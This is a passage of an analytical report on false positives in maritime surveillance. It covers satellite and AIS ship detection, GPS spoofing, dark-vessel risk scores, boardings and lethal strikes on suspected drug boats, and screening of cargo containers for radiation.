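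Global Fishing Watch uses the messages a ship broadcast before and after a satellite image was taken to calculate the probability that the ship matches a detection in the image. Paolo and colleagues found that this works much better than projecting the ship's position from its course and speed. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes software on a satellite that matches ships between successive images. Matching on position alone risked false matches even in moderately busy water, and adding each ship's size removed them. But at a crowded anchorage off Port Said, where the images were also slightly misplaced on the map, real matches were still hard to tell from false ones.

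Matching a radio broadcast to the wrong ship can create two errors. If software assigns a tanker's broadcast to a nearby cargo ship, the tanker appears not to be broadcasting and the cargo ship takes on the tanker's identity. If the tanker is under sanctions, the cargo ship becomes a suspect too.

False detections cause a bigger problem at this step, because a wave or a rock never has a matching broadcast. Suppose an area contains 1,000 ships, of which 900 are broadcasting, and a detector has 77% precision and 77% sensitivity. It finds 693 broadcasting ships and 77 dark ones, and adds 230 objects that are not ships. If the software correctly matches 95% of the detected broadcasting ships, about 35 are left without a broadcast. The analyst then receives a list of 342 supposed dark vessels, of which only 77, or 23%, are dark vessels, even though 77% of the detector's original detections were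 ships.

Comparing images from different days would remove many false detections caused by rocks and oil platforms, since these don't move. Waves and clouds need a different filter because they move.

### Estimating type and size

Whether a missing Automatic Identification System (AIS) signal is suspicious depends on the kind of ship. International rules require AIS on ships above 300 gross tons on international voyages, ships above 500 gross tons on other voyages, and all passenger ships. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, which an overhead image doesn't show directly.

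Paltrinieri and colleagues estimate a ship's tonnage from its length, width and type. On their own test set, the estimates were off by 14% on average when the method used the true dimensions, and by 58% when it used dimensions that software had measured from the radar image. An error of 58% could make a 280-ton boat with no duty to broadcast look like a 440-ton ship that is breaking the rules.

Their software also identified a ship's type correctly 77% of the time, choosing among general cargo ships, bulk carriers and fishing vessels. But general cargo ships made up about 69% of the data, so a program that always answered "general cargo" would have scored about 69% if the test images had the same mix.

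Skylight reports 78% accuracy for ship type. For fishing vessels, it reports a sensitivity of 70% and a precision of 82%, so nearly one in five ships that it labels as fishing vessels is something else. It also reports 94% accuracy in distinguishing stationary ships from moving ones, but the table behind that figure shows that the software recognised only 9 of 3,217 stationary ships. The overall accuracy was high because almost all the ships in the data were moving and the software classed almost everything as moving. Anyone who used those estimates to look for loitering dark ships would find very few.

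### Honest ships in false places

A ship normally broadcasts the position that its satellite-navigation receiver computes, usually from GPS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver can't compute a position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger false signals, so the receiver computes a wrong position and the ship broadcasts it, often through no fault of the crew. Many sources, including most vendors, call both jamming.

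The best independent count is in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), which analysed broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The software flagged a position if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 kilometres from where the ship's earlier motion would have put it. It recorded an episode only when at least 70% of a ship's positions in a half-hour window were flagged. It then looked for places where many ships had episodes at once.

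The team found 31 such zones, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Outside reports confirmed spoofing in 13 of those 22, and in these 13 alone it affected more than 1,000 vessels. To check for false alarms, the team ran the software on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing. The software flagged a median of under 0.1% of vessels per port, and never more than 1%.

The number of vessels flagged depends heavily on the threshold. In the Gulf of Mexico zone, the strict rule flagged 13 vessels at the monthly peak, while a looser rule that counted any single impossible position flagged 1,196. The strict figures are a lower bound, because the method ignores short episodes and small displacements.

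Some of these zones later proved dangerous. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after spoofing. Five months earlier, other ships had shown the same false straight-line tracks there, at the same latitude to five decimal places.

The 2026 counts of satellite navigation interference come from commercial trackers. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* counted 1,735 episodes affecting 655 cargo-carrying ships in the first days of the Iran war, which began on 28 February. Most episodes lasted three to four hours. The vendor Windward reports about 978,000 events for the first quarter in *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*. It says 98% of them were in the Middle East Gulf, where they affected more than 1,100 vessels. That is nearly 900 events per ship, compared with fewer than three in the Lloyd's List count.

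Windward's later figures don't fit either. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* quotes Windward's counts of 5,131 incidents a day worldwide and 124,235 affected vessels in the third quarter, or about four incidents per vessel. The company probably changed what it counts, so its figures can't show whether interference rose or fell during the year.

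Some false positions are easy to spot. In May 2026, about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). False positions in plausible places do more harm. Windward describes interference that made ships appear at Iranian ports, which set off sanctions alerts at banks, insurers and charterers. It had seen the same problem in June 2025, when it counted more than 3,000 affected vessels in twelve days. According to gCaptain, the ship-tracking service MarineTraffic said that spoofing near the coast of the United Arab Emirates could make a stationary ship appear to be sailing through the Strait of Hormuz.

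An honest crew may be unable to avoid signal interference. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that Gulf states may be interfering with signals on their own shores to divert Iranian drones. Windward itself says being in a jammed area is not a sign of risk. The interference also makes a ship's own broadcasts less useful for checking other alerts. Those broadcasts were often unreliable in the waters off Iran in the spring of 2026, when US forces nearly boarded the Chinese ship.

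Comparing ships is a good way to distinguish those that fake their own positions from those whose positions are falsified by someone else. In the zones that Raymaker and colleagues found, the affected ships typically came from about 30 flag states, and so many unrelated operators are unlikely to have faked their positions together. By contrast, the tanker Hyperion, later sanctioned for carrying Russian oil, appeared inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions.

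The comparison would fail if someone misdirected a single honest ship. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Lloyd's List that Iran has often been accused of misdirecting particular ships into its waters to capture them. Software that looks for many ships moving together would classify such a ship as deceptive or as having a faulty transmitter.

### Warships that were not there

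In February 2021, nine Swedish Navy ships appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish Navy said the positions were false. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, analyst Bjorn Bergman writes that he and his colleagues had seen many impossible tracks before, including ships circling in the Utah desert, but those came from real ships broadcasting a wrong position. The Swedish tracks looked completely normal, and it seemed that no ship had broadcast at all.

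In an earlier case, someone running simulated sailing races fed made-up yacht positions into a public AIS website, which passed them on to other data services. A position that appears on several tracking sites may therefore come from a single false entry.

AIS messages contain the position, speed and course shown on a ship's display, as well as data that transmitters exchange to coordinate with each other. The analysts found a pattern in the full messages that distinguished the false Swedish positions from real ones, and searched their global database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, had stretches of track with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

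It was also odd that only antennas on shore, and no satellites, had picked up the messages giving the suspect positions. One antenna in Gdynia, Poland, reported a ship near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away, although such antennas usually reach about 60 miles.

The analysts checked the suspect tracks of 15 vessels from seven countries against satellite images taken at the same moment, and in every case the image showed no ship at the suspect position. When the same vessels had normal tracks, a ship was visible where it should have been. In one radar image the 100-metre US survey ship Bruce C. Heezen was missing, while two fishing trawlers about a third of its length were plainly visible nearby.

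The comparison with normal tracks makes this strong evidence, because it rules out the possibility that the satellites couldn't detect these ships. The satellite images confirm only 15 of the nearly 100 suspected cases, because many of the other tracks had no image from the right time. The analysts don't know who made the false tracks or how they entered the data. A forger using different software might not leave this pattern.

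Some false AIS tracks could have had serious consequences. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while a live webcam showed it docked in Odessa. A few days later the ship did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. A commander who relied on AIS that week would have seen both a false approach and a real one.

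### From dark to illicit

A ship that really is dark may still be doing nothing wrong. AIS rules vary by country, size and activity, and most small boats are exempt. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared five years of satellite images with AIS data and found that 72 to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. In many fishing grounds, being dark is normal and is little evidence that any one boat is doing something wrong.

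Between 21 and 30% of activity by transport and energy vessels was also missing from public tracking. Large cargo ships and tankers generally have to broadcast AIS, so a missing signal should be more telling for them than for other vessels. But most of the untracked ships were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, so many may have been broadcasting all along.

Many analysts look for gaps, where a ship stops broadcasting and later resumes. Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea*, name three causes: too many ships transmitting at once, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and someone switching the transmitter off. Even switching it off can be mundane. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) notes that some ships do so while moored, although the rules require them to keep transmitting.

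In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022), Welch, Clavelle and colleagues tried to isolate the deliberate gaps in vessels' radio signals. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, a later study that used the same approach, describes the steps. Researchers discard gaps in areas of very poor reception and gaps that begin or end within 50 nautical miles of shore. They then test several rules on gaps with known causes and keep the rule with the highest precision and lowest false-positive rate.

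This left Welch and colleagues with more than 55,000 suspected switch-offs by fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. Some were probably for safety, since tuna boats often stopped transmitting in areas with many pirate attacks. Trawlers off Alaska were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, while US authorities could still follow them on a separate government system. Other cases look much worse, such as the Oyang 77, which switched off its signal nine times beside Argentina's fishing zone before the Argentine coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally.

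More than 40% of the fishing vessels in those waters had at least one suspected switch-off. If 5 boats in 100 fish illegally and all 5 switch off at some point, an alert for any switch-off would flag 40 boats, 35 of them fishing legally, for a precision of 12.5%. Nine switch-offs by one boat next to the same boundary are far rarer and therefore much stronger evidence. The researchers say they can't tell which of the 55,000 suspected switch-offs were illegal.

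### Scoring behaviour

A behavioural risk score combines several such signs, usually gaps, loitering and meetings at sea, where ships can transfer cargo out of sight of port authorities. Each sign has innocent explanations. During the Iran war, gCaptain reported that many merchant ships were anchored, loitering or waiting in the Gulf because the strait was too dangerous. Meetings are also common. A gCaptain article based on data from the vendor SynMax reports more than 319,000 ship-to-ship transfers in AIS data for 2025. Welch and colleagues describe one transfer that both ships had permission to make and that took place while a fishing boat's AIS was off.

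Adding up signs of smuggling works well if the signs are independent. An honest tanker in the Gulf in March 2026 could have had a gap in its tracking data because of jamming, a false visit to an Iranian port because of spoofing, and a week of loitering because of the fighting. If each sign is normally five times as common among smugglers as among honest ships, a score that treated them as independent would multiply the odds of smuggling by 125. But the war explains all three signs, so the errors within the score are correlated, and the signs would be nearly as common among honest ships nearby as among smugglers.

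The case for behavioural scores is that sanctions lists go out of date quickly, because they name particular ships and owners can change a ship's name, flag or broadcast identity. According to a count cited in the SynMax article, the number of tankers sailing under false flags rose from about 15 in December 2024 to about 90 by September 2025. Windward says it was tracking 2,108 "dark fleet" vessels in early 2026, of which only 48% were under sanctions. If the company is right about the rest, its method found about 1,100 ships that a check against the lists would have missed.

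That is a vendor's claim, and being on Windward's list doesn't prove that a ship broke any rule. Later sanctions against some of these ships would only partly support the claim, because officials who buy tracking data may be relying on the same signs.

SynMax's best example is more persuasive. In October 2025, the gas tanker CCH Gas appeared in SynMax's satellite images beside a sanctioned tanker off Malaysia while broadcasting a different position over AIS. For about five weeks from mid-November, images repeatedly showed it anchored south of Hong Kong, hundreds of kilometres from its broadcast position. SynMax concluded that the evidence was consistent with the ship having taken on sanctioned Russian gas. The ship broadcast throughout, so an alert for AIS gaps would not have caught it.

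Skilled evaders may commonly broadcast false positions instead of turning off AIS. Raymaker and colleagues point out that insurers and ports treat AIS silence as a warning sign, which gives operators of sanctioned tankers a reason to fake their positions. The team found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably doing so, depending on how strict its rules were. Alerts for silence will tend to miss these ships while still flagging legitimate ones with bad reception.

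Scores seem most useful for deciding which ships to examine first. Pole Star, another vendor, rates 1,913 of 102,075 vessels as high or very high risk, according to ExecutiveBiz. Pole Star's analysts argue that the US Coast Guard should focus on those ships instead of inspecting the compliant majority on a fixed schedule. The company's data also include 33,045 AIS gaps of more than a week in the first five months of 2026, about 17 for every high-risk ship, so an inspector who followed up every long gap would spend most of the time on other vessels. But a short list saves effort only if it contains the right ships, and its length doesn't show how many of the listed ships would turn out to be carrying anything illegal if boarded.

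## Boarding, seizing or firing on suspect vessels

Searching a ship is usually the surest way to find out whether it carries what an analyst or software suspected. An interdiction (stopping, boarding, diverting or seizing a vessel) is therefore a test of an alert as well as a response to it. The boarding called off in 2026 would probably have exposed the false cargo report, but only after armed troops had landed on a Chinese ship. The consequences of a false alert depend heavily on how much a crew can learn before it uses force.

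### From a radio call to disabling fire

Navies and coast guards have several ways to approach a suspect ship:

| Step | What it can reveal | Cost if the ship is innocent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio query | The identity, cargo and destination the crew claims, and whether it answers at all | A few minutes |
| Overflight | Deck cargo, the name on the hull, what the crew is doing | Very little |
| Warning, by radio, flares or shots | Whether the crew obeys an order to stop | Delay and fear |
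| Boarding | Papers, crew, and any cargo the team can reach | Hours of delay and some risk of violence |
| Seizure | The whole cargo, phones and navigation records | Days to months of lost trade |
| Disabling fire | Almost nothing about the cargo | Damage, injury or death |

Officers don't always follow this order. If a ship refuses to stop, they may have to disable it before anyone can board.

Even a radio call can change the decision to board. In the earlier example, a ship had an 8% chance of carrying contraband. If 60% of smugglers but only 10% of honest crews ignore a call, silence would raise that probability to about 35%, just above the 33% that justified boarding under the example's invented costs. A normal reply would lower it to about 4%. If a team boarded the silent ship and found nothing, the probability would fall to about 5%, assuming its searches find hidden contraband nine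 times out of ten.

How strongly a crew's refusal to comply suggests guilt depends on the accusation. In June 2026, US forces fired on the tanker Settebello during the blockade of Iran. Its crew had ignored nearly 60 verbal warnings and eight shows of force, including flares and low passes by aircraft, according to an anonymous US official quoted in AP's *Disabled oil tanker received dozens of warnings before US opened fire* (2026). The crew was accused of running the blockade, so ignoring the warnings was close to proof. Fleeing from a helicopter is weaker evidence that a speedboat is carrying drugs, because its crew may be carrying migrants or may be frightened.

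The US military said it gave the Settebello's crew 15 minutes to leave the engine room before an aircraft fired into it. Three Indian sailors still died, so disabling fire can kill even when the attackers give a warning and aim only to stop the ship.

### Two ships cleared in the Baltic cable case

In January 2025, Sweden and Norway each stopped a ship after a fibre-optic cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland was damaged. Sweden seized the Vezhen, a Bulgarian-owned bulk carrier, on suspicion of sabotage. About a week later, prosecutors concluded that the ship's anchor had broken the cable by accident, because of bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship, and released the ship. Norwegian police, acting on a Latvian request, searched the Silver Dania, a Norwegian-owned cargo ship with a Russian crew. They found nothing linking it to the damage and let it leave the same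 day.

The Silver Dania was a plain false positive. The Vezhen had broken the cable, but not on purpose. Tracking data can show that a ship crossed a cable around the time it broke, but it's much less useful for telling an accident from sabotage. Investigators had to examine the ship and question its crew to tell the difference.

Earlier that month, the UK-led Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries, had activated Nordic Warden. The UK government said the system uses AI to combine ships' AIS broadcasts with other data and calculate the risk posed by each vessel entering 22 areas of interest, then warns member countries and NATO allies about suspicious ones. There is no public evidence that Nordic Warden flagged either ship or that Sweden or Norway acted on one of its alerts. The boardings therefore show how a suspicion can be tested, but they are not known cases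 of AI error.

### How much evidence a seizure needs

Sanctions officials need less evidence to list a ship than prosecutors need to convict its operators. According to gCaptain, the US Treasury's sanctions office can list a vessel if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the ship qualifies. Prosecutors must show that the operators wilfully evaded sanctions, which usually takes a documented pattern of deception. The EU's General Court has annulled some sanctions listings.

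The article also says a seizure takes far more evidence than a listing, but it groups seizure with prosecution. A US judge can usually authorise a seizure on probable cause, well short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. The claim may still be true of the intelligence behind large operations, such as the US seizures of the tankers Skipper, Centuries and Bella 1 between December 2025 and January 2026. The article's data come from a company that sells ship tracking and would benefit if governments wanted longer dossiers.

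In wartime, the reason for seizing a ship may have nothing to do with its cargo. On 19 April 2026, the US destroyer Spruance told the crew of the Iranian-flagged container ship Touska to leave the engine room, then disabled the ship with its five-inch gun, and US forces seized it. The Touska was heading for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas during the US blockade, which was enough reason to stop it. AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026) describes claims by politicians about the cargo. Nikki Haley, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, linked the ship to shipments of chemicals for missiles, and President Trump said it held "a gift from China". China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation.

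In the remarks AFP reported, neither Trump nor Haley cited an inspection, and China's denial is no better as evidence. Unloading a seized container ship and listing its contents should establish what was aboard, though perhaps not the cargo's intended use, since many chemicals used in missile fuel also have civilian uses.

### How false alarms let the real threat through

A mistaken interdiction also takes up the patrol's time. *Assessing Resource Requirements for Maritime Domain Awareness and Protection (Security)* (Gaver, Jacobs and Sato, 2006) models how this affects the search for a real threat. In its main example, one hostile ship travelling at 15 knots takes about 13 hours to cross a square of sea 200 nautical miles on each side. A patrol aircraft searches the square at 250 knots, seeing a patch 25 miles wide, and takes two minutes on average to classify each ship it finds.

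If the aircraft classifies a ship as hostile, it stops searching and follows the ship until two destroyers take over, about 2.2 hours later on average. Six false alarms would therefore take up all the time the actual hostile ship needs to get through.

The share of its time that the aircraft has free for searching is roughly

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + w\,d\,(t + f\,F)}$$

where $w$ is the number of harmless ships, $d$ is the rate at which a searching aircraft comes across any one of them, $t$ is the time needed to classify a ship, $f$ is the false-positive rate and $F$ is the time spent following a suspect. With 200 harmless ships, a searching aircraft finds about 31 an hour. If it mistakes 10% of them for hostile ships, it is free to search only 11% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it is free 37% of the time. Even an aircraft that never made a mistake would be free only 49% of the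 time, because of the two minutes spent on each ship.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 patrols for each of several combinations of traffic and accuracy. A miss here means the aircraft never correctly identified the hostile ship before it left the area.

| Harmless ships | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Hostile ship missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 200 | 1% | 90% | 54% |
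| 200 | 1% | 99% | 49% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 72% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 39% |
| 50 | 10% | 90% | 61% |
| 50 | 1% | 90% | 34% |

With 200 harmless ships, cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% reduced misses by 28 percentage points. Then raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% reduced them by only 5 more. An aircraft that fails to recognise the hostile ship may still identify it on a later pass, but it can't recover the hours it spends following a fishing boat.

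Because of this, lowering a detector's threshold can increase misses as well as false alarms. The vessel detector in the first section had a low, a middle and a high threshold, and the low one flagged every smuggler. In the researchers' formulas, a patrol among 200 harmless ships misses the hostile ship 69% of the time at the low threshold, 52% at the middle one and 56% at the high one.

Checking every ship more carefully doesn't always help. When the researchers assumed that longer looks classified ships more accurately, the best look length fell as the number of harmless ships grew. Ruling out known harmless ships in advance helped a great deal, and the researchers suggested using ships' AIS broadcasts to do this. That would work less well where jamming and spoofing make the broadcasts unreliable. More aircraft also help. In a variant with a 10-mile search patch, 99% accuracy and up to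 100 harmless ships, it took about four aircraft to catch the hostile ship 90% of the time.

The exact percentages are not reliable predictions for a modern patrol. The main model's results are too pessimistic in one respect, because the aircraft keeps no record of ships it has already cleared, and too optimistic in another, because the supply of destroyers is unlimited. A drone could now follow the suspect while the aircraft kept searching, but the force would probably run short of something else, such as trained boarding teams.

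### What the US Coast Guard finds on board

US Coast Guard records provide a rare public count of how often suspicion at sea is correct. Between 1 September 2024 and 7 October 2025, its crews interdicted 212 vessels suspected of smuggling drugs towards the United States. They found no contraband on 41 of them, or 19%, according to a Coast Guard letter reproduced in Malashenko's *Coast Guard Did NOT Report 21% Of Suspected Trafficking Boats* (2025). Of those 41, 24 did not appear to have broken any federal criminal law.

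The precision of these interdictions was therefore about 81%, compared with 8% for the alerts in the earlier example. The difference is presumably because the Coast Guard boards vessels after intelligence reports and sightings have narrowed the list, rather than on a single alert. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require knowing how many harmless boats the Coast Guard considered and left alone.

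Off Venezuela, 3 of 14 vessels (21%) had no contraband. With so few vessels, the long-run share without contraband could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. After Senator Rand Paul published the letter containing these figures, some social media posts reversed the result, claiming that only 21% of the boats had carried drugs.

The rate of empty boats was somewhat higher in an earlier set of figures. Putterman (2025) reports in *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches* that the Coast Guard "disrupted" drug runs in 91 of 125 interdictions in the 2024 fiscal year, or 73%, up from 59% in 2021. The Coast Guard didn't explain what counts as a disruption. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, asked whether the term covers a crew that throws its cargo overboard before the boarding team arrives. If it doesn't, some of the apparent false alarms were smugglers' boats.

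The records are also incomplete. A government audit of fiscal years 2021 to 2023 found that 58% of the Coast Guard's counter-drug case files contained no seizure results, according to Fox News' *Coast Guard rescues stranded boaters after vessel capsizes*. The percentages are probably reliable enough to show that empty boats are common, but not for close comparisons between years.

In the 212 interdictions, the Coast Guard used non-lethal force 105 times to warn or disable boats that wouldn't stop, and never used lethal force. It has had accidents at other times, and The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Reports Best Year Ever for Cocaine Interdiction* mentions a person accidentally shot dead in January 2024. Still, most people on the 41 boats without contraband could expect to go home, and the Coast Guard learned that its suspicion had been wrong.

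### Strikes that destroy the evidence

Since September 2025, the US military has also attacked suspected drug boats from the air. By 1 December 2026 it had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites a slightly lower Associated Press count of at least 246 deaths. The administration says the country is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Democratic lawmakers and some legal experts call the attacks extrajudicial killings, an objection that would apply even if every boat had carried cocaine.

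Boardings have continued alongside the strikes. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Destroys 70th Suspected Drug Boat* (2026) describes operations as lethal when aircraft act alone and non-lethal when boarding teams take part. In September 2026, Marines boarded two boats suspected of supplying smugglers with fuel, took the crews off and blew up the empty boats. Whether a suspect crew survives may therefore depend on which forces are nearby as well as on how strong the evidence is.

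A strike usually burns or sinks the cargo, so nobody can count how many of the vessels carried no drugs, as the Coast Guard did for its boardings (41 out of 212). If the strikes were wrong as often as those boardings, about 16 of the 81 vessels would have carried no drugs, and about 9 would have broken no apparent federal law. Caulkins told Putterman that the military may demand much more certainty before it shoots, so the real numbers could be far lower. In the invented example used earlier, a strike required a 98% probability, which would allow one or two mistakes in 81.

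A dead crew can't be questioned either. Drug enforcement veterans say that captured smugglers provide valuable intelligence about networks on shore, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Completes 68th Lethal Drug Boat Strike*. That intelligence could make later suspicions more accurate.

### The intelligence and the disputed victims

US Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America, typically says that a boat was on a known smuggling route and that "confirmed intelligence" showed its involvement. A route alone is weak evidence, because fishing boats and ferries may use the same water. The case therefore depends on the intelligence, which the command won't release. A spokesperson said it could not discuss "specific sources or methods", according to CBS News' *1 killed, 2 survive U.S. strike on boat in eastern Pacific*. This secrecy prevents outsiders from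 finding mistakes, though publishing an intercepted call might well warn traffickers to change their phones.

The government has been more specific about a strike on 15 September 2025. Democracy Now!'s *Alejandro Was Murdered* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that bags of cocaine and fentanyl had spattered across the ocean and that there was recorded evidence of the boat's departure. The family of Alejandro Carranza Medina, a Colombian who they say died in that strike, told their lawyer that he had been fishing for marlin and tuna. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the US has credible evidence against the boats, according to CBS News' *Pittsburgh attorney files complaint for family of Colombian man killed*. Recovered bags or the recording could do much more to settle the dispute than the video released at the time, which shows a small boat exploding.

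There are also doubts about who was aboard the first boat, which US forces attacked on 2 September 2025. Eleven people died, while almost every later strike killed between one and four. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) asks why a drug boat would carry so many people, and reports an official's admission that a strike may have killed victims of human trafficking. A boat carrying trafficking victims could also have carried drugs, so correctly identifying the cargo doesn't establish who the passengers were.

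*Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report by a human rights group that opposes the strikes, notes that three rescued survivors returned to their home countries and face no charges there. The lack of charges could mean that they are innocent or that the evidence needed to charge them sank.

In another disputed case, Ecuadorian fishermen say that US drones hit their boat, La Negra Francisca Duarte II, on 17 March 2026 and that US personnel then detained them. Ecuador's authorities had cleared the boat that day after a three-hour inspection, according to the lawsuit described in WLRN's *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (2026). The Pentagon has denied involvement, and the incident isn't among the strikes it acknowledges, as Rios notes in *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*.

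Human Rights Watch found satellite evidence of a fire near the boat's last known position but couldn't identify who launched the drones, according to IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026). The inspection is good evidence that the boat was harmless, much better than any available for most of the boats destroyed, but it is still not known who attacked the boat.

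According to BTPM's *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing whether the military followed its six-phase targeting procedure in the strikes, but not whether they were legal. That procedure ends with an assessment of the results, so the review could at least establish how anyone checked what the boats had carried.

### Whether software picked the boats

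No automated system is publicly known to have helped choose the boats. The obvious candidate is Maven, a system built by Palantir that can detect objects in images and help plan strikes. *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, an article in the newsletter The After-Action Report, reports that Southern Command has used Maven for years. A former adviser said the system had once identified a drug-running vessel that a crew then boarded. Asked about the strikes, the command refused to say which tools it used.

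There are two partial denials. General Francis Donovan, who leads the command, told senators in March 2026 that "only humans" had taken part in the previous night's targeting process, but added that data had helped them decide. He was describing one night, and he didn't say where the data came from. A source familiar with the operations said Special Operations Command was adamant it hadn't used Maven in the strikes.

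A lawyer quoted in the article argues that the fast pace of the strikes suggests the use of AI. That is weak evidence, since 73 disclosed attacks in 15 months is little more than one a week. A better argument is that Maven is meant for finding small boats across a vast area, so some use of it is plausible, perhaps only to find boats that people then investigated. A record of what first drew attention to each boat would show whether the system was used, but Southern Command hasn't published one.

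## Screening cargo containers

US seaports receive more than a million containers a month, and hardly any hold a threat. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can't open them all, so its officers use shipping documents, X-ray images and radiation detectors to choose a small number to search. Because government auditors have examined this screening for two decades, far more is known about its errors than about those of most military systems.

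### One container's route into the country

At least 24 hours before a US-bound container is loaded onto a ship, the shipping line sends CBP the manifest, and the importer sends ten further details, including the country of origin. CBP's Automated Targeting System compares this information with intelligence and enforcement records. One set of rules checks for signs of terrorism, such as a missing address or a company that matches a known suspect. Each rule that matches adds a fixed number of points, and the total determines whether the shipment is classed as low, medium or high risk.

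According to the Government Accountability Office audit *Supply Chain Security* (2012), officers called targeters then review every medium-risk and high-risk shipment. They must hold the high-risk ones for examination unless they can explain the risk away. They research the companies using business databases, visa records and web searches, and sometimes find that a clerical error produced the score. These sources are a better check than rereading the manifest, the kind of document behind the false cargo report of 2026.

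If a targeter selects the tiles, CBP takes an X-ray or gamma-ray image of the closed container. An officer looks for anything that doesn't fit, such as a dense block among even layers of tiles, and may then have the container opened. Whether or not CBP takes an image, a truck will almost certainly carry the container between two radiation detectors before leaving the port.

| Check | Share of sea containers | What it can reveal |
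| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance data and risk score | all | Suspect companies, missing or inconsistent details |
| X-ray or gamma-ray image | about 2% | Shapes and densities that don't match the declared goods |
| Radiation portal | about 99% | Radiation above a set level |
| Handheld identifier | those that set off the portal | The isotope giving off the radiation |
| Physical search | those that officers still suspect | The goods themselves |

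The 2% is for fiscal year 2024 and comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows*, while the 99% is a CBP figure from 2012. gCaptain reports container imports of 25.5 million twenty-foot units in 2024. Most containers are forty feet long and count as two units, so that is roughly 13 or 14 million containers, of which CBP imaged perhaps 270,000. Traffic has hardly changed since, falling by 0.4% in 2025 (Descartes, *The Global Shipping Report*) and rising by 0.8% in the first nine months of 2026 (Global Trade).

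CBP imaged a larger share of sea containers in 2011, just over 4%. It now mostly images rail cars and vehicles. Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official, told Congress that the agency had scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal 2025 (Sabatino (2026), in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*). In fiscal 2024, it imaged 98% of rail cars and 15% of commercial trucks.

The image and the radiation check complement each other. Heavy shielding can hide a radioactive source from the portal, but the shielding itself shows up in an X-ray as a dense mass. This helps only if someone selects the shielded container for imaging.

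### Alarms from tiles and cat litter

Many ordinary goods are slightly radioactive. Granite, ceramics and clay cat litter contain traces of uranium, thorium and potassium-40, and many fertilisers are rich in potassium. The standard portal's large plastic panels detect radiation well but measure its energy too poorly to identify the source. Customs officers call an alarm from such goods a nuisance alarm, because the portal has detected real radiation from a source that isn't a threat. This report counts nuisance alarms as false positives.

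GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reports hundreds of thousands of nuisance alarms a year, from more than 20 million containers and 100 million vehicles. That is between 0.1% and 0.8% of all traffic, though the rate for a load of tiles must be far higher. By 2012 no examination had found a terrorist weapon in a container, so every alarm up to then had been a false positive for that threat.

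After an alarm, the truck usually drives slowly through a second portal to confirm it. An officer then scans the container with a handheld device that identifies radioactive isotopes by the characteristic energies of their gamma rays, such as 662 kiloelectronvolts for caesium-137 and 1,461 for potassium-40. The device matches the peaks in the energy spectrum to a library of known isotopes. Potassium-40 is expected in fertiliser, but caesium-137 in a load of tiles would need an explanation. CBP's rules require officers to identify the source of every confirmed alarm, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal* (2022).

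The handheld device is a good second check because it measures something that the portal barely measures. But a smuggler could pack uranium among bags of cat litter, which gives off harmless radiation. The litter would account for the alarm, and its radiation could hide the uranium from the handheld device, which engineers call masking. Officers therefore can't safely dismiss an alarm just because the manifest lists a radioactive product.

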